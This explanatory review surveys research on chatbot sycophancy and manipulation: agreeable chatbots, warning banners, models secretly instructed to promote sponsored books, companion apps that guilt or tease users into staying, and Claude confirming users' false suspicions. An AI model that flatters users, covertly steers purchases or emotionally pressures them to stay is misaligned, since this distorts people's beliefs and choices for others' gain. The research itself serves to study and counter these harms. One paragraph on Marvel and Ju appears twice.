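In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants each hold short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who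 preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so some people evidently recognised the difference and valued it.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some held 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. By the end, those with the agreeable chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20).

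The drop in satisfaction was statistically linked to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. Users would find it hard to trace such an effect to the chatbot, because they would experience it as slight disappointment with other people. The effect was small, though, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable change in how much time people spent with others or in their intellectual humility. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where uncritical support was most likely to matter.

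In another experiment, with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with an agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one, and they considered that person's perspective just as much. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues asked, so this isn't a failed replication, but it adds to the suspicion that criticism accounts for part of the gap in the *Science* paper.

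### Slanted advice can still be better than none

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a pessimistic answer. Each of its 1,510 participants did ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money and deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for about three minutes or went straight to the decision.

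The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap between users who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It should have widened if users had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82% of 249 experts predicted that it would. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

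A more flattering version, in which 77% of the considerations were supportive, removed the benefit, leaving the two groups about as far apart as they would have been without a chatbot. So sycophancy affected people's choices, but at ordinary levels the useful information in the chat outweighed its effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a slant and correct for it. Suppose a user knows that a chatbot usually offers six points in favour of their idea for every four against. This user learns little from hearing six and four, but hearing five and five is a sign that the idea has problems. Someone who thinks chatbots are neutral would read the same six and four as encouragement.

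People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, too, sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of heavy chatbot users, although they were no better at spotting it. People may therefore learn to discount a chatbot's approval without recognizing it as flattery. In both studies, people chose how much they used AI, so the groups could differ in other ways.

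A smaller gap between opposing groups isn't always an improvement, because both groups could be drifting towards the chatbot's opinion. On the tasks without a correct answer, participants became more confident that they had chosen well, but nobody can check whether they had.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but about three-quarters leaned less towards the user than the chatbot in the experiment did. Sycophancy showed no upward or downward trend after 2024. Participants also found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so the preference for agreement that Ibrahim and colleagues found may hold only up to a point, or may be weaker when people want a correct answer than when they want to feel understood.

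Different comparison groups explain much of the apparent conflict with the other experiments, because a flattering chatbot can easily be more useful than no chatbot but less useful than a frank one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared one with a critical chatbot, *Invisible Saboteurs* compared one with a chatbot that corrected mistakes, and Batista and Griffiths compared one with random examples.

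The kind of problem also matters. A chatbot that favours a user's guess about a tax bill can still explain how the tax brackets work, which helps whatever the user guessed. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot usually has only that user's account. The flattering replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is often what the user lacks.

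Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions and found no sign that the chatbot pushed people further apart on them. But people have little to defend when deciding how to split $3 with a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where a person's identity is at stake, as it may be when someone is deciding whether to apologise to a friend.

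## Does being told about flattery protect people from it?

If users mistake a chatbot's approval for an independent opinion, telling them that it approves of almost everything could help them correct for it. Some proposed laws would require warning labels based on this assumption. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a conflict from their own life with a flattering chatbot.

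### A banner made people trust the chatbot less

The researchers showed volunteers up to four ambiguous disputes, such as one about excluding someone, and enrolled those who had been through something very similar. Each participant then sent eight messages to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Cheng and colleagues had used the same method when they found that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict. The chatbot also had instructions not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it.

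One group saw no banner. The others saw one of three above the chat throughout the conversation:

- **Basic.** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy.** After stating that the chatbot is AI, this banner continued, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Impact.** This banner repeated the sycophancy text and added that such behaviour "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

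The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. Afterwards, 98 to 99% of each group correctly identified it as an AI, including the group that saw no label. Almost 30% of that unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one.

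The two banners about flattery lowered people's opinion of the chatbot slightly. Moral trust, roughly whether it seemed honest and well-meaning, fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the sycophancy banner and 0.16 with the impact banner. Willingness to use it again fell by 0.15 and 0.11, respectively. Trust in its performance and its perceived objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either banner. A drop of 0.11 means that the average person who saw no banner rated the chatbot higher than about 54% of those who saw one.

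The researchers then asked participants whether they thought they had been in the right. They also measured repair intent, meaning how far participants agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. No banner had a statistically significant effect on either measure.

### The experiment leaves room for a modest benefit

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a useful effect, so Ibrahim and colleagues set d = 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They would count a result as support for their prediction that banners don't help only if its 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. An improvement means a lower score for feeling in the right and a higher score for repair intent.

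| Measure | Banner | Effect (d) | 95% interval | Excludes an improvement of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | Basic | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.06 | Borderline |
| Feeling in the right | Sycophancy | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.03 | No |
| Feeling in the right | Impact | −0.09 | −0.20 to 0.02 | No |
| Repair intent | Basic | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Repair intent | Sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
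| Repair intent | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

Only two of the six results clearly meet the criterion, and one of those is for the banner that doesn't mention flattery. The experiment gives good evidence that the impact banner didn't make people noticeably more willing to repair the conflict. It is inconclusive about whether either flattery banner made people less sure they were in the right.

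The criterion is somewhat strict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also used a threshold of 0.15 to test whether a plain AI label makes a difference, but they compared it with a 90% interval, as is common in such tests, and that interval was well within the threshold. If Ibrahim and colleagues had used 90% intervals, the basic banner's effect on feeling in the right would also have been within the threshold, and the sycophancy banner's effect on repair intent would have been right at the limit. But either flattery banner could still have reduced the feeling of being in the right by about 0.17 or 0.18.

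The difference between changed perceptions and unchanged influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The impact banner lowered perceived objectivity by an estimated 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by an estimated 0.09. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are nearly the same. The sycophancy banner's effects on perceived objectivity and performance trust were only just significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.049).

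A further problem is that every participant talked to the flattering chatbot. To know how much of its influence a banner removed, researchers would need to know how people respond to a chatbot that doesn't flatter them:

share of influence removed = (score with flattery − score with flattery and a banner) ÷ (score with flattery − score with a neutral chatbot)

The experiment provides the numerator of this fraction but not the denominator. A neutral chatbot like the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, could have provided the denominator.

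In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, people felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale after flattery than after criticism. On the rough assumptions that the standard deviation was 1.5 points and that flattery and criticism each caused half of that gap, the impact banner's effect of −0.09 would be about 0.14 points, or roughly a quarter of flattery's influence. The confidence interval would range from removing more than half of that influence to slightly increasing it.

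In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning about political persuasion rather than flattery. In the larger of their two experiments, the warning changed attitudes by less than two points on a 100-point scale, but across both experiments such warnings removed about half of the attitude change.

It is also unclear how people should have answered after a fully effective warning. Suppose a user starts out 70% sure of being in the right, and takes the chatbot for an honest judge that would back them 80% of the time if they were right and 30% of the time if they were wrong. By Bayes' rule, its support should raise their confidence to

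(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 86%.

If a banner then convinces the user that the chatbot backs everyone, the chatbot's support is no evidence that they are right, and their confidence should return to 70%. They would still think they were in the right, and might see no reason to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues measured these opinions only after the conversation, so their results can't show what participants thought beforehand. The disputes were also ambiguous, and some participants may well have been right.

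### A similar result in political discussions

Ibrahim and colleagues also report that, in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues don't give the size of the effect, so it isn't clear whether Marvel and Ju ruled out a small benefit or only failed to detect one. Still, the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to personal quarrels, where people have their pride to protect.

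A larger experiment could narrow the uncertainty. If researchers split 4,000 people evenly between a warning and no warning, the 95% interval would extend about 0.06 either side of the estimate, compared with about 0.11 in the banner experiment. An estimate close to zero would then rule out a benefit of 0.15.

Pooling the results of several different warnings would be less conclusive, because the average can be close to zero even if one warning works. If five of six warnings had no effect and the sixth had an effect of −0.24, the simple average would be −0.04.

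Ibrahim and colleagues also report that *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues don't give the size of the effect, so it isn't clear whether the study ruled out a small benefit or only failed to detect one. Still, the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to personal quarrels, where people have their pride to protect.

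### Feeling understood is only part of the explanation

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think of a chatbot when they stop to assess it, while flattery works by making them feel understood. Neither flattery banner detectably reduced how understood, validated or cared for people felt (effects of at most 0.07). This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because people could still feel understood after a warning without that feeling being what influences them.

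Rathje and colleagues (2025) came closer to a test in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which covers three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In the third experiment, a one-sided presentation of facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

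Feeling validated seems to be a better explanation of why people like these chatbots than of why their opinions shift, at least in politics. Personal conflicts could be different because the user supplies most of the facts.

One-sided facts would also explain why a warning helps so little. Say a user skipped a friend's birthday dinner, and the chatbot points out that the friend gave only two days' notice. A user who has read the banner can dismiss the chatbot's sympathy and still find the point about short notice convincing, because it is true. The user needs facts from the other side, such as that everyone else managed to come, and the banner doesn't supply them.

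Similarly, the explanation about AI made readers of the misleading economics article less trusting but gave them no counterargument.

### People may accept the warning but not apply it to themselves

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their banners may have failed because of the third-person effect, people's tendency to accept that something influences others while doubting that it influences them. A reader might agree that chatbots flatter people but believe that this affects only someone more gullible. The researchers compare this with preventive health, where people act on a risk only when they feel personally at risk. They didn't ask participants to estimate the chatbot's influence on themselves and on others separately, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

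A user could also accept that the chatbot flatters them and still believe they deserved its approval this time. Someone who has gone over a quarrel for days has plenty of reasons to think so, and the chatbot's verdict matches a conclusion they had already reached. PsyPost reports that participants tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, as one would expect if people treat their own opinion as neutral. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves higher relative to the average person on several desirable traits.

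Users normally see only their own conversations. If they watched a video of the same chatbot validating other people, they might doubt that they had earned its approval.

For a more personal demonstration, users could describe the same quarrel to the chatbot from the other person's point of view. Researchers use this method to test models. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, for example, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a model both sides of the same conflict and counted how often it told each person that they weren't to blame. A user who received two favourable verdicts would know that they couldn't trust both, and might learn something about the other person's case from the second reply. Counting a model's verdicts doesn't show whether people would then change their minds.

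A warning about flattery could do harm if it led people to ignore all of a chatbot's advice. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was sycophantic but still improved users' accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, and users who ignored it would have lost that benefit.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning could backfire by making people wrongly think they understand how the system works, so that they rely on it more. Their results offer little support for this. In all three banner groups, people felt slightly less in the right than people who saw no banner, although the differences could be due to chance.

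### Insincere flattery also works between people

Flattery from people also often works even when the recipient recognises it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense. Most participants recognised the praise as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*.

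Chan and Sengupta distinguished people's explicit attitude to the store, which they form by thinking about it, from their implicit attitude, which arises automatically. To bring out the implicit attitude, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question. According to HKUST (2010), where they did the research, these participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more highly than participants who could take their time. Implicit attitudes were also better than explicit ones at predicting how likely people said they were to buy from the store.

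In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. When they chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon. Among those who chose three days later, 80% did. Chan and Sengupta argue that the considered judgement had become harder to recall by then, while the pleasant impression remained.

If the same happens with chatbots, measuring people's reactions straight after the conversation will make a warning look more effective than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues took all their measurements in a single session, so they can't tell whether the banners' effect on people's willingness to use the chatbot again fades within days.

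The store and the chatbot are only partly comparable. Chan and Sengupta measured attitudes towards the flatterer, and found that people warmed to the store even though they had seen through its flattery. The flattery banners made people cooler towards the chatbot, at least for the moment, but it is unclear whether they changed what people thought about their own behaviour. Someone can keep a comforting opinion of themselves after they stop liking the flatterer who encouraged it. The leaflet study therefore shows that recognising flattery doesn't always neutralise it, but it isn't direct evidence about why the banners had so little effect.

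The study also found that people who wrote about one of their good qualities before seeing the leaflet were less affected by the flattery, while people who wrote about something they wanted to change in themselves were more affected. Chan and Sengupta concluded that flattery works partly because people want to feel good about themselves. Many people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel probably resemble the second group, since they are already wondering whether they behaved badly. It would be easy to test whether writing about a good quality before a chatbot conversation helps, but a study of a shopping leaflet is weak evidence that it would.

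### Other kinds of warning have done better

The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested were no more elaborate than the flattery banners, but they cut political persuasion by about half. The chatbot in their experiments usually argued against the participant's opinion, so people who distrusted it had a reason to keep that opinion. People find it less comfortable to distrust a chatbot that flatters them, because they then have to doubt themselves.

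This difference could explain the contrast, but no experiment has varied it directly, and one result counts against that explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a chatbot argue for a policy to both supporters and opponents, and found no evidence that disclosing the chatbot's aim affected the two groups differently.

The timing of a warning may matter as well. The flattery banners stayed the same throughout the conversation, while the software in *AI Watchdog* (2026) could respond to individual messages. The study's 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that used five manipulative tactics, one of them sycophancy. One of the five groups saw a warning when the software detected a tactic, and could dismiss it. Participants in that group went along with the chatbot's steering 54% of the time, compared with 72% in the group without warnings.

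That figure covers all five tactics, and each group had only 30 people, so it doesn't show that a timely warning works against flattery in particular. The study does confirm that people recognise flattery poorly. Participants could click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative, and they flagged 4% of the sycophantic ones. In 77% of cases they chose the option that the flattery favoured, a higher rate than for any other tactic. These comparisons between tactics were exploratory, and some of the favoured options may have been more attractive than others regardless of the tactic.

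### A less flattering chatbot may be safer but less popular

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies need to change how chatbots behave, for instance by having them present several perspectives or ask questions before validating the user. This would give users the side of the story that a banner leaves out.

Naveed and Fain tested how far plain instructions can change a model. They gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and compared it with the same model under its default behaviour and under two sets of instructions to flatter, one mild and one strong. A simulated user then repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. Its accuracy under this pressure was:

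| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| None (default) | 59.6% |
| Flatter strongly | 8.7% |

People liked the accuracy-first version least. In one experiment, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. In another, 198 participants used one for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. The two flattering versions scored no better than the default, so a company would have gained nothing by making this model more sycophantic, but making it less sycophantic would have lowered its ratings.

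It isn't clear that users of the accurate version ended up better off. Its feedback led people to expand their emails more than the mildly flattering version's did, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. In the policy discussions, participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small or moderate differences. But people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident in their opinion than people who used the default, even though it was instructed to stay respectful and not to disagree for the sake of it.

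## Do users notice when a chatbot is steering or selling to them?

Advertising is always planned, whereas a chatbot can flatter users without anyone intending it to. Ads have spread quickly in ChatGPT since OpenAI introduced them in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

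*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants from several messages, runs an auction and places the winning ad. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows a new format in which grocery ads with pictures and "Learn more" buttons appear while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing ads in the waiting time between prompts.

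Other companies are also bringing advertising and shopping into their AI products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note that Google has had ads in its AI search summaries since 2024 and that Amazon and Walmart have shopping assistants. They cite an estimate that about 23% of US consumers bought something with AI help in December 2025.

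An ad with a picture and a button is visibly separate from the chatbot's answer, but that separation disappears if a company has the chatbot recommend the product in its own words. Salvi and colleagues tested both approaches.

### Persuasion moved shoppers far more than placement

The two preregistered experiments, run in January and February 2026, included 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between $3 and $10, and chose one to receive. (The researchers later found they couldn't deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiments.) In the chat groups, each person talked to one of five leading models from different companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

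Whenever someone asked the chatbot for a kind of book, the software found the five closest titles and randomly chose one to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and a shopper who ignored all promotion would choose the sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each of the five groups had about 400 people.

| Group | How sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book |
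|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | At the top of ordinary search results, unlabelled | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement | First in the chatbot's row of books, with a neutral description | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | As above, but the model had instructions to push them strongly and keep this secret | 61.2% |
| Chat, persuasion with label | The same push, with a "Sponsored" label and advance notice that the chatbot would promote some books | 55.5% |
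| Chat, hidden persuasion | The same goal, but the model had to avoid raising suspicion | 40.7% |

Salvi and colleagues found that replacing the search page with a chatbot made no detectable difference to the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers raised that share by 34 percentage points. The study found no significant differences between the five models.

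The models almost always praised sponsored books, and often tied them to the shopper's stated tastes. Other books were 55 percentage points more likely than sponsored ones to come with a caveat or warning, and 42 points more likely to get a flat description that gave no reason to read them. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether a shopper chose the sponsored book. The link is a correlation, because the researchers did not control when the models used each tactic. They could hardly measure the effect of praise, because nearly every sponsored book received it.

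The chatbot rarely gave praise that was provably false, so checking facts would have exposed little of the steering. To detect it, a shopper would have had to notice that four out of five books sounded slightly dull.

### A "Sponsored" label removed little of the effect

Persuasion added 34.4 points to the rate in the chat placement group and 38.8 points to the rate in the search group. The label and the advance notice together took away 5.7 points, which gives

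share of the effect removed = 5.7 ÷ 34.4 = 17%, or 5.7 ÷ 38.8 = 15%.

The difference of 5.7 points wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, widened to allow for ten comparisons between groups, runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. A drop of 15.2 points would mean the label removed about 44% of what persuasion added to chat placement. Salvi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a real effect of six points. They also ran the unlabelled group in January and the labelled one in February, so they didn't assign people at random between the two.

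Even so, the label fell far short of cancelling out the persuasion. If shoppers had completely discounted the chatbot's praise of labelled books, their choices should have roughly matched those in the chat placement group, where 26.8% chose a sponsored title. Instead, the share was more than twice as high. The models still used nearly the same tactics as before, and occasionally they presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

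Telling the models to hide their persuasion cut its effect by 20.5 points, over three times as much as the label did. Models given this instruction described the other books more fully and tied the sponsored ones to the shopper's tastes less often. This suggests that limiting how chatbots may promote products could protect shoppers better than a label.

The experiments didn't include a labelled book with a neutral description, which would have been closer to the ads in ChatGPT. So the weak result for the label doesn't show that users ignore the labels on those ads.

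### Most shoppers reported no bias

After the task, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of these picks that were really sponsored, so someone who picked four books, one of them sponsored, scored 25%. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

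| Group | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who did | Detection score for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with label | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Most people never noticed the persuasion, but those who did usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting. The 22.3% may slightly overstate how many shoppers noticed, because about 11% also reported bias in the placement groups, where their picks were not much better than guesses. Some people will probably report bias whatever they have seen. The share who noticed hidden persuasion was statistically indistinguishable from this 11%.

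Among shoppers who were shown labels on sponsored books, 60% reported no bias even though they had read that the chatbot would promote some books. This result is harder to explain. Some may have overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them but taken "bias" to mean something worse than open advertising. If so, the score of 35.1% understates how many people knew which books were sponsored. The researchers could have separated the two groups by asking which books carried a label.

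The score is a better measure of whether people thought the sponsorship had slanted the chatbot's advice. Shoppers need to realise the advice is slanted to discount it, and a label on a book doesn't make that obvious.

### A full explanation changed a few more minds

Participants could keep their chosen book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups, so shoppers targeted by persuasion valued their choice about as much as the others did. They were also about as confident that the book suited them. It is therefore hard to show that the persuasion left them worse off, at least when all the books matched their request.

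Salvi and colleagues then told everyone what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be chance, by 3.2 in the chat placement group, and by about 5 in each of the three persuasion groups.

After this explanation, the share of the labelled group who kept their book fell from 38.8% to 33.8%. That was almost exactly as large a fall as in the groups without labels, although the labelled group had already seen which books were sponsored and so should have learned less from the explanation. Of the 155 people in the labelled group who had first kept their book, 23 (about 15%) now took the dollar, while three switched the other way.

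Salvi and colleagues conclude that the label identified the sponsored product but did not make people see the chatbot's arguments as part of the advertisement. If they are right, a notice explaining that the chatbot was trying to sell the book and would play down the alternatives might work better. The experiments support this only indirectly. Participants got the explanation from researchers who said the study was about manipulation, and asking the same question again can itself prompt people to reconsider. The explanation also came after participants had chosen, when a real customer might already have paid.

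The stakes were also low. Most people gave up a book with an average price of $7.40 for one dollar, so they can't have cared about it much. Someone choosing a laptop or a pension might judge the chatbot's advice more critically, or rely on it more because the choice is harder.

### People recognise crude tactics more easily than polite ones

People are more likely to recognise manipulation when they can compare it with something neutral. In web design, "dark patterns" are features that mislead or pressure users, such as a hidden opt-out. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to conversation and lists 11 kinds, including excessive flattery, favouring a brand, posing as a professional and prying into private matters. In interviews, 34 people aged 18 to 29 saw one manipulative reply and one neutral reply for each kind.

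Users readily objected to replies that broke a clear social rule, such as sexual role-play or a chatbot posing as an authority. They also objected to prying, overconfidence, unfounded agreement and signs of a commercial agenda. They more often failed to notice politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or accepted them as how chatbots normally talk. This was especially common among people who were concentrating on a task, or who relied on AI and doubted their own judgement.

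The interviewees' sensitivity to commercial agendas seems to conflict with the e-book shoppers' failure to notice them. The two groups most likely differed because the interviewees had a neutral reply to compare, while the shoppers saw only one version of each description. Shi and colleagues also cite reports that a conversational search service was testing "sponsored follow-up questions", which are ads written as the next question a user might ask. Those users wouldn't have an unsponsored version of the conversation to compare either.

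Interviewees who recognised a tactic didn't always resist it. Most resisted when they thought it was deceptive or worked against them, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred manipulative replies that felt comforting, convenient or entertaining.

They also disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed companies and developers, some the model and some the users, and many said responsibility was shared or unclear. The uncertainty is reasonable, because users normally can't see a chatbot's instructions and so can't tell whether a company ordered a slanted reply or it emerged from training. But a user who thinks the fault was their own, as several students did in *Invisible Saboteurs*, has no reason to complain to the company or a regulator.

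The interviewees were young, mostly students, and all regular chatbot users, so older or less experienced people may recognise different things. The interviews also used ready-made examples, so they don't show how people react when a chatbot uses such a tactic on them.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and say it was leaving, 200 times per app.

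In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to delay the user's exit. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used it.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types and tested five, leaving out replies that ignored the goodbye. In a preregistered experiment, 1,161 US adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of the five tactics, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table covers only people who sent at least one more message, about 50 for each tactic.

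| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – |
| Pleading ("I exist solely for you") | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 21% |
| Too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 6% |
| Demanding an answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 11% |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 33% |
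| Teasing ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 4% |

The teasing reply held people longest and drew the fewest objections. In the conversations the researchers examined from that group, everyone responded with curiosity, usually by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. The threat of restraint drew the most objections, including "Are you threatening me?" People stayed longer but did not enjoy themselves more. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity in the teasing group and to anger in all five manipulation groups.

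Many also stayed out of politeness. Among people who wrote back, 43% did so courteously, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to return later. These people knew the chatbot's messages were meant to keep them talking, but they still stayed longer because they followed the manners they would use with a person.

De Freitas and colleagues probably overstate how much of the extra time was due to manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer, whereas most of the other replies invite one. A friendly question about the person's evening might have kept people for another message too, but the experiment didn't test that. The extra time was also short, at less than two minutes even for the teasing reply. People with a long attachment to a companion might react quite differently from participants who had used one for 15 minutes.

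In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app. Pleading and coercive messages had the strongest effects. A company that watches for complaints might therefore drop those messages and keep the teasing ones, which work better and annoy fewer people.

### Users often approve of advice they later regret

A chatbot can also lead people astray when no company has anything to gain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the study with outside researchers.

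They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Anthropic gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job. Claude might give them a false idea of how well suited they are to other work, or lead them to put salary above the creative fulfilment they really care about. It might also write a cover letter that leaves out what motivates them, which they then send unchanged. The definition is broader than manipulation, because it doesn't require a hidden aim.

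Transcripts rarely show what a person values or did next, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the potential for disempowerment from none to severe. They also had it look separately for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

| Type | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
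| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Figures in the last column can be higher than those beside them because they also include conversations with only moderate potential. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

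The falsehoods usually began as users' own suspicions, which Claude confirmed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built on each confirmation. In other conversations, Claude declared a partner "toxic" or wrote a complete message for the user to send. Anthropic stresses that users weren't passively manipulated, since they usually asked for the verdict or the script. This conclusion suits the company, but it also fits the conversations. A user who watches only for unwanted pressure would therefore miss most of these cases.

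The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them.

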